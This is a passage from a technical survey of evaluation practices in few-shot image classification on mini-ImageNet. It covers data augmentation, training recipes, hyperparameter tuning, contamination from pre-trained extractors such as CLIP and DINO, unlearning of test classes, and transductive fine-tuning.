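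A convincing test of convergence would need each method's validation curve to continue well past its peak. It would also need a suitable learning-rate schedule for each method, since accuracy can level off at one learning rate and rise again when the rate drops.

Few benchmarks fix these training choices in advance. *Meta-Dataset* (2019) prescribes no training procedure, although in its own experiments every method could start from the same pre-trained weights. *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification* (2020) trains ProtoNet and MatchingNet on 150,000 tasks for a large base dataset and 40,000 for smaller ones.

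### Basic augmentation

Data augmentation alters the training images at random so that the network rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. Chen and colleagues used random crops, left-right flips and small colour changes. They trained the plain baseline with and without these, using Conv-4:

| Test | Without augmentation | With augmentation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-shot | 36.35 ± 0.64 | 42.11 ± 0.71 | 5.8 |
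| 5-shot | 54.50 ± 0.66 | 62.53 ± 0.69 | 8.0 |

Augmentation raises the baseline's 5-shot accuracy by about two thirds as much as replacing Conv-4 with ResNet-18 does. Augmenting the baseline also cuts the lead of RelationNet, the best episodic method with Conv-4, from 12.1 points to 4.1. Chen and colleagues say that earlier implementations left augmentation out, so the baseline overfitted and researchers severely underestimated it.

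The 1-shot gain is less certain. The published score for the baseline without augmentation is 41.08%, almost five points higher than Chen and colleagues got in their own run. They acknowledge this and suggest that the augmented baseline might also score higher if their run matched the published one. They do not report the episodic methods without augmentation, so the experiment does not show whether supervised training benefits more from augmentation than episodic training does.

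Augmentation affects how long a network can usefully train. When Chen and colleagues ran the baseline without augmentation on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, validation accuracy was best after only 5 epochs. A budget of 400 epochs can suit a method with augmentation but badly overfit the same method without it, so researchers can choose a fair budget only after they have settled the augmentation.

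### Training tasks that differ from the test tasks

Harder training tasks can raise a score, even though episodic training is meant to match training tasks to test tasks. In Chen and colleagues' runs with Conv-4, ProtoNet gained 2.4 points at 5-shot when trained on 20-way instead of 5-way tasks, and 3.3 points at 1-shot when trained on 30-way tasks. A network has to separate classes more finely to tell 20 of them apart. Each task also contains more images, so the harder problem may not account for the whole gain.

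Using 5-way training for every episodic method kept Chen and colleagues' main comparison consistent, but it lowered ProtoNet's score by those two to three points. 5-way training also needs less GPU memory. A 20-way task with 5 support and 15 query images per class has 400 images, which must all fit into memory together, and Chen and colleagues warn that this may rule out deeper networks.

The number of shots can also differ between training and testing. FRN reconstructs a query image's feature map from each class's support images and predicts the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original. With ResNet-12 on 1-shot mini-ImageNet tests, it scored 65.33 ± 0.20% after training on 1-shot tasks and 66.45 ± 0.19% after training on 5-shot tasks. The number of classes also changed, from 25 in the 1-shot training tasks to 20 in the 5-shot ones, which kept each task at 400 images.

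The number of shots used in training can determine whether a new method appears to beat older ones. On 1-shot tests with cropped bird photographs and Conv-4, FRN scored 68.27% after 1-shot training and 73.48% after 5-shot training. The best competing method scored 69.64% after training on 1-shot tasks, so FRN's lead of almost four points depends on 5-shot training that the other method did not have.

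Chen and colleagues tested a mismatch in the other direction, training on 5-way tasks and testing on tasks with more classes. With ResNet-18 and five shots, Baseline++ led ProtoNet by 2.0 points on 5-way tests and by 5.9 points on 20-way tests. They attribute the wider gap partly to the 5-way training of the episodic methods. Their results suggest that this is not the main cause, because the plain baseline, which does not train on tasks at all, went from leading ProtoNet by 0.6 points on 5-way tests to trailing it by 2.9 on 20-way tests.

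### Six additions to the recipe

Newer methods often come with general training techniques that have little to do with few-shot learning. Li and colleagues measured several of them by adding one at a time to existing methods, with ResNet-12 on mini-ImageNet:

- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas.
- Mixup blends two whole images, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same ratio.
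- Self-distillation trains a second, identical network from scratch to imitate the outputs of the first.
- Rotation prediction turns the training images and adds a second classifier that has to tell how far each one has turned.
- Label smoothing takes a little weight off the correct label and spreads it evenly over all classes, which discourages overconfident predictions.
- Global labels tell an episodic method which of the 64 base classes each image belongs to. Ordinary training tasks only number their classes from 1 to 5, so the same number can mean a dog in one task and a bus in the next.

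The table gives the gains, in percentage points, that Li and colleagues state in their text. A dash means they state none for that combination.

| Addition | Test | ProtoNet | R2D2 | DN4 | RFS-simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 1-shot | 2.24 | 3.75 | – | 2.08 |
| CutMix | 5-shot | 3.69 | 5.71 | – | 2.20 |
| Mixup | 5-shot | 2.57 | 2.54 | – | 0.41 |
| Self-distillation | 1-shot | 2.18 | 2.06 | 0.65 | – |
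| Self-distillation | 5-shot | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.73 | – |
| Rotation prediction | 1-shot | 0.94 | 2.57 | 0.55 | – |
| Rotation prediction | 5-shot | 3.27 | 1.17 | 1.39 | – |
| Label smoothing | 5-shot | 1.05 | 1.90 | – | 1.31 |
| Global labels | 1-shot | 6.46 | 2.52 | 4.34 | – |

These gains are as large as the leads researchers often cite when promoting new methods. RelationNet's published 1-shot lead over ProtoNet and RFS-simple's published 5-shot lead over MetaOptNet are both about one point. In *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023) use one point as their threshold for a meaningful difference because they consider it the gain usually needed for a machine-learning conference, though they admit the choice is arbitrary. Fourteen of the fifteen 5-shot gains in the table exceed one point, and six exceed two. A paper that uses label smoothing or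 CutMix only for its own method could therefore report a typical improvement even if the method is no better.

Giving every method the same addition can still change the gaps between them. Without CutMix, R2D2 trails RFS-simple by 4.3 points at 5-shot. With CutMix, R2D2 reaches 80.32%, which is 1.4 points above RFS-simple without it. Adding RFS-simple's own CutMix gain of 2.2 points brings it to about 81.1%, so it leads R2D2 by less than one point when both use CutMix.

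ProtoNet's gain from global labels is the largest, at 6.46 points (from 57.10% to 63.56%), but it needs the most careful interpretation because several things changed at once. Li and colleagues first pre-trained the extractor on the 64 base classes and then continued with episodic training. They also replaced ProtoNet's usual squared distance with cosine similarity and used different augmentation in the second stage. Before any episodic training, the pre-trained extractor scored 60.64% with a nearest-neighbour rule on vectors scaled to length one. About 3.5 points of the gain were therefore available from pre-training and scaled vectors, and the remaining 2.9 came with the second stage and its new augmentation.

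Self-distillation trains two networks in turn, and the global-label runs add a pre-training stage, so some of their gains may come from the extra training.

The effect of an addition depends on the method and on what its training recipe already includes. SKD-GEN0 is RFS-simple with rotation prediction added during pre-training. In LibFewShot's main comparison, it scores 83.06% at 5-shot, 4.2 points above RFS-simple and a larger gain than any of the three episodic methods got from rotation prediction. When Li and colleagues added self-distillation to SKD-GEN0, using the original paper's settings, the score rose by only 0.2 points.

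Published gains can also shrink when other researchers re-run a method. The paper that introduced RFS-simple reports that self-distillation raised the method's 5-shot accuracy from 79.64% to 82.14%. Using that paper's settings, Li and colleagues started from almost the same accuracy, 79.57%, but reached only 80.17% after distillation.

### One recipe for all methods or equal tuning

A single recipe removes many unwanted differences, but it can favour the methods that happen to suit it. LibFewShot contains a clear example, because Li and colleagues ran many methods twice, once with each paper's original settings and once with the shared ones. MTL, like RENet, combines global labels with episodic training. With ResNet-12 at 5-shot, the two scored as follows:

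| Settings | RENet | MTL | RENet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each paper's own | 82.13 | 75.86 | 6.3 |
| Shared | 79.90 | 79.16 | 0.7 |

The shared recipe lowered RENet's score by 2.2 points and raised MTL's by 3.3. Much of RENet's large lead under the original settings therefore came from MTL's weaker recipe, but the shared recipe also understated RENet's best performance.

The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, can matter far more than this. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) compared two common optimisers by fine-tuning all the weights of CLIP, a large model pre-trained on images and text, on a few labelled images per class. SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam first divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size. With few images, this estimate is too small, so Adam's steps are too large.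 On three datasets, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's.

With the same learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 14.51% accuracy with Adam and 74.93% with SGD across six datasets and five numbers of shots. When Mrabah and colleagues reduced Adam's learning rate so that its first step matched SGD's, Adam reached 76.03%. Starting with a lower learning rate or raising it gradually also restored Adam's accuracy. Earlier papers had concluded that full fine-tuning overfits when images are scarce, but Mrabah and colleagues argue that the optimiser was the main cause of the poor results. The size of the gap may not carry over to mini-ImageNet networks trained from scratch, but the experiment shows that using the same learning rate for two training procedures does not guarantee a fair comparison.

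Using one optimiser for every method does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues used Adam with the same initial learning rate for all their methods. Miranda and colleagues also used Adam throughout their 2022 comparison, partly because SGD can make MAML's training diverge. Requiring SGD would handicap MAML, and requiring Adam at an unsuitable learning rate could ruin full fine-tuning.

Settings that only one method uses also make comparison difficult, because a shared recipe doesn't cover them and they can change which method wins. In the 2023 comparison by Miranda and colleagues, supervised pre-training beat the full version of MAML on mini-ImageNet when MAML took 5 adaptation steps at test time, but lost when MAML took 10. Both results used ResNet-12 and passed the one-point threshold.

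Equal tuning means using the same number of trials to find good settings for each method, though the settings themselves can differ. Researchers would run, say, 25 trials of every method with different learning rates, schedules and augmentation, compare the trials on the validation classes, and test only the best configuration on the novel classes. A method would then be much less likely to lose because its learning rate had been chosen for another method.

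Evidence on how many tuning trials are needed comes from reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) used up to 200 trials for each pair of algorithm and dataset. Most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials, which the paper recommends as a practical compromise. In tasks with continuous controls, however, the ranking of algorithms stayed sensitive to the number of trials even after scores had begun to level off. Ranking methods reliably may therefore take more tuning than finding good settings for each one. Few-shot classifiers may need a different number of trials, since their training and settings differ.

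Methods given the same number of tuning trials can use very different amounts of computation. At the training times that Miranda and colleagues report for the small network, 25 trials would take about 77 GPU-hours for supervised pre-training and about 3,000 for MAML. With equal computation, supervised pre-training would get roughly 40 trials for each MAML trial. Equal trials also favour methods with few settings, because 25 trials cover a small set of options much better than a large one. Tuning takes less computation when all methods share frozen weights, as in the experiments of Luo and colleagues, because each trial repeats only the adaptation, not the training.

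The choice of tuning data also matters. *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2019) chose its fine-tuning settings by hand on 1-shot validation tasks from mini-ImageNet and kept them for three other benchmarks. *ProKeR* (2025), which adapts CLIP to new datasets, reports results for two ways of choosing settings. The first is to choose each method's settings on ImageNet and use them on ten other datasets, which suits applications with too few labelled images for a validation set. The second is to choose them on a few validation images from each dataset. Mini-ImageNet has 16 validation classes, so methods can be tuned on the benchmark itself, but a method that needs such tuning may do worse than its score suggests where no validation data exist.

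When full tuning is impractical, researchers can at least choose shared training settings that favour the older methods. The FRN paper found settings that worked for ProtoNet and used them for FRN too, changing them only where training became unstable. If a new method wins with settings chosen for its competitor, better tuning is probably not the reason, though FRN's 1-shot results had a separate advantage because the model was trained on 5-shot tasks.

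## Feature extractors pre-trained on outside data

Most of the recipes above train the extractor on mini-ImageNet's 38,400 base images. Many newer systems instead start from an extractor pre-trained on a much larger collection. This can raise 5-way 1-shot accuracy from 60–70% to more than 90%, but it can also break the benchmark's central rule that the novel classes are new to the system.

### What the pre-training data contain

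Mini-ImageNet's 100 classes all come from ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so most of mini-ImageNet's 600 images per class must come from the training set. An extractor pre-trained on all of ImageNet has therefore trained on most of the test images and on several hundred other images of each novel class.

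Pre-training can expose an extractor to the test material in three ways:

- Test-image exposure: the data include the photographs that later appear in the test tasks.
- Class exposure: the data include other photographs of the novel classes.
- Name exposure: the data pair photographs of a novel class with its name, usually in a caption. Class labels have a similar effect, because they mark which photographs belong together.

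DINO, a training method that uses no labels, involves the first two. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) used it to pre-train networks on ImageNet in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. One network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on different crops of the same photograph. This training includes the novel classes' photographs without their labels.

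CLIP learns to match images with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports a training set of 400 million image–caption pairs from the web. The CLIP team collected them with 500,000 search queries. These included the entries of WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its classes, so the team was searching for captions that name those classes.

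DINOv2, a successor to DINO, has a larger and more deliberate overlap. For *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) started from curated collections that include ImageNet's training set and added similar web images. They removed near-duplicates of their benchmarks' test and validation images. This removes near-duplicates of ImageNet's own validation images, but not of mini-ImageNet's test images, most of which come from ImageNet's training set.

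| Extractor's training data | Test images | Other images of novel classes | Names or labels of novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet base classes | no | no | no |
| ImageNet without labels (DINO) | yes | yes | no |
| ImageNet with labels | yes | yes | labels |
| ImageNet and similar web images (DINOv2) | yes | yes | no |
| Web images with captions (CLIP) | uncertain | yes | captions |

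### Scores above 90%

In *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) continued training pre-trained extractors on the base classes, using episodic ProtoNet training. For some other benchmarks, they also fine-tuned the network on each test task. The table gives their 5-way results for mini-ImageNet and for CIFAR-FS, a similar benchmark of small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset. ViT-small and ViT-base are vision transformers, and "supervised" means training on ImageNet with labels.

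| Extractor | Pre-training | Mini-ImageNet 1-shot | Mini-ImageNet 5-shot | CIFAR-FS 1-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | none | 36.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| ViT-small | DINO | 93.1 | 98.0 | 81.1 |
| ViT-small | supervised | 97.7 | 99.4 | 86.2 |
| ViT-base | DINO | 95.3 | 98.4 | 84.3 |
| ViT-base | CLIP | 93.1 | 98.1 | 85.3 |
| ViT-base | supervised | 99.2 | 99.8 | 88.2 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 46.1 | 60.3 | 54.1 |
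| ResNet-50 | DINO | 79.2 | 92.0 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 78.9 | 92.2 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 91.7 | 97.4 | 77.0 |

The transformer architecture alone does not explain the high scores, since ViT-small without pre-training gets only 36.5%. The score for ResNet-50 without pre-training is uncertain because the main paper gives 72.2% at 5-shot and the supplement gives 60.3%. The paper's comparison with earlier methods also lists ProtoNet's published mini-ImageNet scores under CIFAR-FS.

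Hu and colleagues treat supervised pre-training as an unfair upper bound because its labels cover the novel classes. In their experiments, these labels seem to help most on mini-ImageNet, where replacing DINO with supervised pre-training removes 60% to 83% of the 1-shot errors, depending on the network, compared with only 13% to 27% on CIFAR-FS. The two benchmarks also differ in image size and difficulty, so the labels' coverage of the novel classes may not explain the whole difference.

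In a footnote, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that DINO's training data overlap with the test images. They doubt that this explains much, because CLIP scores about as well and, they write, its YFCC100M training photographs do not overlap with the test images. But according to the CLIP paper, a filtered subset of YFCC100M made up only part of CLIP's training data. The comparison also cannot rule out an effect of class exposure, because both extractors were exposed to the test classes. CLIP trained on about 300 times as many images as DINO, which could offset any advantage DINO gained from the test images.

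The scores do not establish whether exposure to test images helped DINO. With ViT-base at 1-shot, DINO leads CLIP by 2.2 points on mini-ImageNet and trails it by 1.0 on CIFAR-FS, as one would expect if exposure helped. But with ResNet-50, DINO's lead is larger on CIFAR-FS (2.3 points) than on mini-ImageNet (0.3 points).

### How much duplicate images matter

Researchers have measured test-image exposure more directly by searching pre-training collections for copies of test images, as the CLIP paper did for 35 datasets. The paper split each dataset into images with and without a near-duplicate in the training data, then compared the model's accuracy on the images without one with its accuracy on the whole dataset. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the largest estimated gain in overall accuracy was 0.6 percentage points, on a dataset of bird photographs. On Country211, which tests whether a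 model can identify where a photograph was taken, 21.5% of the images overlapped but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. The captions of the duplicates often did not mention the location.

*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) had found something similar with a supervised extractor, whose accuracy barely changed when near-duplicates were removed from the training or test data. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) also found that models had no detectable advantage on test images flagged as closely resembling images in a public pre-training collection. Of 20 flagged scans, at most one was an exact duplicate, while the others showed the same view of different patients.

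Such studies have limits even for duplicates. The CLIP team could not check how many copies their detector missed among 400 million images, and the duplicated images may be easier or harder to classify than the rest. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) warns that the number of leaked images can differ between models trained on different data, which matters when comparing extractors. Newer detection methods, such as the one in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), look for signs of leaked test sets in a model's behaviour instead.

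The larger limit is that a test image with no duplicate in the pre-training data can still show a class the model was trained on. If CLIP has trained on thousands of captioned photographs of golden retrievers, it can still recognize the breed after one duplicate is removed. Duplicates may therefore add little to accuracy even if exposure to the classes and their names adds a lot.

### When class names are enough

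CLIP can classify an image without any labelled examples. It turns each class name into a short sentence, such as "A photo of a dog", converts the sentence into a vector and picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's. Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette (2024), in *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification*, tried this on 10,000 mini-ImageNet tasks, using a large CLIP model with no further training:

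| Information used | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Support images only | 75.05 ± 0.23 | 96.65 ± 0.06 |
| Class names only | 99.38 ± 0.02 | 99.38 ± 0.02 |
| Both, with averaged probabilities | 97.63 ± 0.08 | 98.88 ± 0.09 |

With class names alone, CLIP scores 99.38%, or about one mistake in every two tasks of 75 query images. Adding a support image for each class makes it less accurate. The 99.38% score therefore measures what CLIP learned about the classes in pre-training, not how well it learns from a few examples. ProtoNet and the other standard methods do not receive the class names, so they solve a different problem.

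Class names help CLIP only if they carry information it can use. Omniglot's handwritten characters have class names like "Tagalog character 1". In Meta-Dataset's tasks, which vary the number of classes, CLIP scored 6.48% on Omniglot using the names and 68.96% using the support images.

### Removing the test classes by unlearning

The cleanest way to test CLIP on unfamiliar classes would be to retrain it without them, but its training data are not public and training is expensive. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) instead tried to make the trained model forget the classes. They call the resulting test "inductive", meaning that the classes are new to the model, not that the method classifies each query image separately.

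They used an unlearning method called Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter much more for the target classes than for other images. It needs a "forget set" of images from the target classes and a "retain set" of other images. For each weight w, it estimates the importance F for each set from the squared gradients of the classification loss. A weight with a large F has a strong effect on the loss for those images. The method then applies this rule:

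If F_forget > α · F_retain, replace w with βw, where β = min(λ · F_retain / F_forget, 1).

All other weights stay the same. α determines how selective the method is, and λ determines how strongly it shrinks the selected weights. With α = 10 and λ = 1 (invented values), a weight with importance 50 for dogs and 1 for the retain set would shrink to 2% of its original value. If its importance for dogs were only 5, it would not change.

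Kravets and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, one at a time: dogs, cars, birds, flowers, aircraft, human actions and the general collection Caltech101. Mini-ImageNet was not among them. After unlearning, CLIP's average accuracy without labelled examples was about 3.5%. They then tested 14 few-shot methods, including their own, SEPRES. They ran 5,880 experiments, covering every combination of four unlearning strengths, 14 methods, seven datasets, five numbers of shots (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) and three random seeds.

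The main results come from the mildest unlearning. The prompt-learning method CoOp fell from an average of 71.4% to 15.3%, and the 13 existing methods lost about 55 points on average. The ranking also changed. CLIP-LoRA, which trains small additions to CLIP's weights, scored slightly above PromptSRC, another prompt-learning method, on the original model but slightly below it after unlearning.

SEPRES lost only 19 points. It combines learned prompts with a learned correction to each class's final text vector, so it can add information about a class without passing that information through CLIP's frozen layers.

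All 14 methods build on CLIP's matching of images with text, which unlearning disrupts. The results therefore do not show how much accuracy would drop for a method that compares only image vectors, such as ProtoNet's nearest-class-mean rule.

### Whether unlearning removes only the intended knowledge

Kravets and colleagues checked for side effects by measuring CLIP's accuracy on five other datasets, covering food, satellite images, textures, scenes and plant diseases. Average accuracy fell by about 0.6 to 3.2 points, depending on the forgotten dataset and on how they weighted the five. In a comparison on dogs, cars and flowers, another unlearning method, SalUn, removed the target classes completely but lowered accuracy on the other datasets by 36 points, compared with 2.8 for the chosen method.

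These five datasets are a limited check because most have little in common with the forgotten classes. If unlearning dogs also damaged CLIP's knowledge of wolves or cats, tests on food and satellite images would probably not reveal it. The largest loss came after unlearning flowers, and one of the five datasets contains images of plants.

As a stronger check, Kravets and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet. Some of these "oracle" models never trained on a chosen group of classes (dogs, birds or vehicles), while another trained on all classes and then unlearned the group. If unlearning works as intended, few-shot methods should score about the same on both kinds of model. The table shows accuracies averaged over all numbers of shots. The first two columns use the original CLIP and the seven datasets, and the last two use the ImageNet-trained models.

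| Method | Original CLIP | CLIP after unlearning | ImageNet model after unlearning | Oracle, classes never included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 71.4 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| PromptSRC | 74.7 | 20.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| CLIP-LoRA | 74.9 | 19.2 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| SEPRES | 75.4 | 56.4 | 25.3 | 15.7 |

Kravets and colleagues conclude that the two conditions have similar effects. The averages for the 13 existing methods differ by at most three points between conditions. But nearly all of these scores are below 12%, and methods that fail in both conditions would score similarly whether or not unlearning had worked.

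SEPRES is the only method that scores well enough for a useful comparison, and it averages almost ten points more on the unlearned models than on the oracles. With 16 labelled images per class, the gap grows to 18 points (41.8% against 24.0%). The most likely explanation is that unlearning hides some knowledge of the classes without erasing it, and SEPRES recovers it from a few examples. The oracles were also somewhat weaker on other classes (48% to 53% accuracy against 55% to 56%), but this difference seems too small to explain the whole gap.

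This weakens the claim for SEPRES more than it weakens the criticism of existing benchmarks. SEPRES leads the next-best method by 15 points on the unlearned ImageNet models but by only 4 on the oracles, so much of its advantage may depend on knowledge left after unlearning. CoOp does badly both on classes the model has unlearned and on classes it was never trained on. Its 71.4% on the original CLIP therefore seems to depend heavily on prior knowledge, although the size of the 56-point drop depends on this unlearning method and these datasets.

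Kravets and colleagues concede that unlearning is hard to guarantee, but say a better unlearning method could replace theirs in the same procedure. In *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite the Kravets study as showing that CLIP's training data leak class information into benchmarks.

### The case for counting prior exposure

Anyone building an image classifier today can download CLIP or DINOv2 for free. One could therefore argue that a test that removes these models' prior knowledge evaluates a system nobody uses. Hu and colleagues argue along these lines. They accept that class overlap violates the definition of few-shot learning used in meta-learning research, but say it does not prevent a fair test of how quickly a system can build a classifier from a few labels. They advise practitioners to adopt a better pre-trained extractor before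 trying a more sophisticated few-shot method.

The argument is convincing for class and name exposure when the user's classes are common. A shop that sorts photographs of shoes benefits from the shoes in the pre-training data. The argument is much weaker for test-image exposure, because the shop's new photographs will not be in that data. A test of the product should therefore use new photographs, even if the classes are familiar.

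Prior exposure also helps much less when the user's images are unlike those on the web. Hu and colleagues tested their DINO-based ViT-small on 5-way 5-shot tasks with chest X-rays and got 27.3% accuracy, only three points more than ProtoNet with a small ResNet and not far above the 20% expected from guessing. Kravets and colleagues give emerging diseases and new types of harmful AI-generated content as cases where the classes really are new. A mini-ImageNet score of 98% is weak evidence of accuracy in either situation.

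### Comparisons within and across extractors

Two adaptation methods that use the same frozen pre-trained extractor start with the same exposure to outside data, so the difference in their accuracy shows which one makes better use of that extractor on the tested classes. Li, Wang and colleagues compared methods this way on five extractors and ten datasets. CLAP, a simple linear classifier, beat a weighted average of text and image vectors by a mean of 1.9 points, even when they chose the weight using the test labels.

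The ranking of methods on a shared pre-trained extractor may not hold for classes the extractor has not seen, because the methods can benefit unequally from its exposure to the test classes. A method that relies on class names gains more from pre-training captions than one that uses only the support images, which is why PromptSRC and CLIP-LoRA could swap ranks after unlearning. Comparing methods on a shared extractor can show which to use for familiar classes, but finding out which learns new classes better requires a test with unfamiliar ones.

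The ranking of methods can also change when a pre-trained extractor replaces one trained on the base classes. Hu and colleagues tested ProtoNet and MetaOptNet with DINO's ViT-small. MetaOptNet had beaten ProtoNet with ResNet-12 in earlier work, but with ViT-small ProtoNet scored higher, by 93.1% to 92.2% at 1-shot on mini-ImageNet and by 81.1% to 70.2% on CIFAR-FS. MetaOptNet's CIFAR-FS score was also lower than the 72.8% it had reached with ResNet-12. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the extractor and pre-training data freely, report both, and judge each new method by its improvement over simple baselines on the same extractor.

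When two methods use different extractors, the whole difference in their accuracy can't be attributed to the methods. ProtoNet with DINO's ViT-small scores 98.0% at 5-shot and MetaOptNet with ResNet-12 scores 80.0%, but they also differ in architecture, amount of training data and exposure to the novel classes. Comparing CLIP with DINO on mini-ImageNet is unfair even with the same architecture and adaptation method, because only DINO is known to have been trained on the test images. These scores can still help a user choose between complete systems for similar images.

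Researchers could directly measure how DINO's exposure to the 20 novel classes affects its mini-ImageNet results by pre-training the extractor on ImageNet without them. This would remove only 2% of the classes, so the amount of data would hardly change. Caron and colleagues report that training DINO with a vision transformer takes about three days on 16 GPUs, so many research groups could run the experiment. The largest CLIP transformer took 12 days on 256 GPUs.

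## Differences in test data, image size and access to query images

Two papers that report a 5-way 1-shot score on mini-ImageNet may have run different tests. *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, by Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues, lists several such differences in two footnotes as reasons to read published scores with caution. Some change a score by a point or two, but letting the classifier use all the unlabelled query images at once raised the paper's 1-shot score by eight points.

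### Dataset versions and training classes

The 2016 and 2017 versions of mini-ImageNet contain different classes, and a citation does not always identify which version a paper used. *Object-Level Representation Learning for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2018) credits its split into 64 training, 16 validation and 20 test classes to the 2016 paper, although Vinyals and colleagues trained on 80 classes and tested on 20. *One-Way Prototypical Networks* (2019) reports 80 training and 20 test classes but cites the 2017 split, which suggests that the 16 validation classes were used for training. *Learning to Learn with Indispensable Connections* (2023) reports 64 training, 12 validation and 24 test classes. This may be a mistake in the description, but if it is accurate, the test set has four more classes than the standard one.

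Adding the validation classes to the training data is common, so Dhillon and colleagues report results with and without them. The extra classes increase the feature extractor's training data from 64 classes to 80, and from 38,400 images to 48,000. With WRN-28-10, they raised the accuracy of Dhillon and colleagues' three methods by 1.8 to 2.4 points. MetaOptNet's published scores are about 1.4 points higher with the extra classes. On tiered-ImageNet, a larger benchmark with 351 base and 97 validation classes, adding the validation classes made little difference to the same three methods.

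Training on 80 classes instead of 64 raises accuracy on mini-ImageNet enough to distort a comparison. LEO, a method that adapts a compressed version of the classifier's weights, scored 61.76% at 1-shot after training on all 80 classes. MetaOptNet scored 0.9 points higher when trained on 64 classes and 2.3 points higher when trained on 80. The two methods also use different feature extractors, so even the comparison at 80 classes is imperfect.

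Training on the validation classes leaves no unseen classes for choosing settings. Sung and colleagues used the validation classes only to monitor how well RelationNet generalised. Dhillon and colleagues monitored pre-training with other ImageNet photographs of the base classes, which can reveal overfitting to particular images but not to the classes themselves.

### Image size, cropping and augmented support images

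Most of the original ImageNet photographs are several hundred pixels wide, while mini-ImageNet's copies are only 84. Dhillon and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues went back to the full-size originals. Their 224-pixel inputs therefore kept detail that the 84-pixel copies have lost. Enlarging an 84-pixel copy to 224 pixels would not restore that detail, so readers cannot tell from the input size alone how much information the images carried.

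Larger images do not necessarily lead to higher scores. With ResNet-18 at 5-shot, the plain baseline scored at least as high on LibFewShot's 84-pixel images as on Chen and colleagues' 224-pixel images, although the training recipes also differ.

Researchers also prepare test images in different ways. According to Li and colleagues, early papers resized each image directly to 84 × 84 pixels, while later ones cropped the centre, as is usual in ordinary image classification. Directly resizing a 500 × 375 photograph keeps the whole scene but makes objects look 25% narrower. A typical centre crop first shrinks the photograph to 128 × 96 pixels and then keeps the middle 84 × 84, which preserves the shape of objects but removes 43% of the picture. Cropping probably helps when the object is in the middle and hurts when it is near the edge.

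Even LibFewShot's test procedure is not the same for every method. RFS-simple and three related methods also augment the support images at test time. They make several randomly altered copies of each labelled image, for instance by cropping and flipping it, and train the classifier on all of them. A method that compares averages can instead take the mean of the copies' vectors, which makes the class average depend less on how one photograph is framed. The technique is legitimate, because the system still receives only one labelled photograph per class in a 1-shot task. But almost any adaptation method could use it, and only these four do in LibFewShot's main comparison, so part of their lead may come from the augmented copies. Li and colleagues switched this step off when they used RFS-simple as the starting point for their study of episodic training.

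### Settings that change with the number of shots

The 1-shot and 5-shot scores in one table row often come from two systems with separately chosen settings, though readers usually take them as results for a single system. Dhillon and colleagues report that some of LEO's settings differ between test protocols by up to six orders of magnitude. Snell and colleagues trained ProtoNet differently for the 1-shot and 5-shot tests. Dhillon and colleagues kept their own settings fixed across benchmarks and shot counts, and they estimate that tuning two of them for each benchmark and shot count would have added one to two points throughout.

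The number of query images also varies. Most papers use 15 per class. *TADAM* (2018) uses all the remaining images of the five classes, which in a 5-shot task means 595 per class and 2,975 in total. Extra query images make the accuracy on each task more precise without changing its expected value if the method classifies each query image on its own. They can change the predictions of a method that processes the query images together.

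### How transductive fine-tuning works

In inductive testing, a system classifies each query image using only that image and the support set. In transductive testing, it may use all the unlabelled query images of the task at once. These images can help classification even without labels. For example, if the feature vectors of the 75 query images form five clear clusters, a classifier can draw its boundaries between the clusters, even when the single support image of a class lies at the edge of its cluster.

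Dhillon and colleagues built a simple transductive method from ordinary fine-tuning. They first train a network to classify the base classes. For each test task, they add a linear classifier on top of the network's 64 base-class scores. The starting weights for a new class are the average score vector of its support images, with negative values set to zero, scaled to length one. They then adjust all the weights Θ, including those of the feature extractor, to minimise

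(1/Nₛ) Σ −log p(y | x) + (1/N_q) Σ H(p(· | x)).

The first sum runs over the Nₛ support images and is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives each image's correct label a high probability. The second sum runs over the N_q query images and needs no labels. H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities and measures how uncertain the prediction is. With five classes, it is 1.61 when all are equally likely, 0.46 when one has a probability of 90% and the others 2.5% each, and 0 when one has a probability of 100%.

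Fine-tuning makes 25 passes over the task, each with one weight update for the support images and one for the query images. The second update lowers the entropy of the network's predictions for the query images, which makes them more confident. Because similar images share features, this update tends to move whole groups of them towards one class. In a task that Dhillon and colleagues plotted, the query vectors started far from the support vectors of their classes and ended mostly clustered around them, while accuracy rose from 64% to 73.3%. However, a group can also move towards the wrong class, so lower entropy does not ensure correct predictions.

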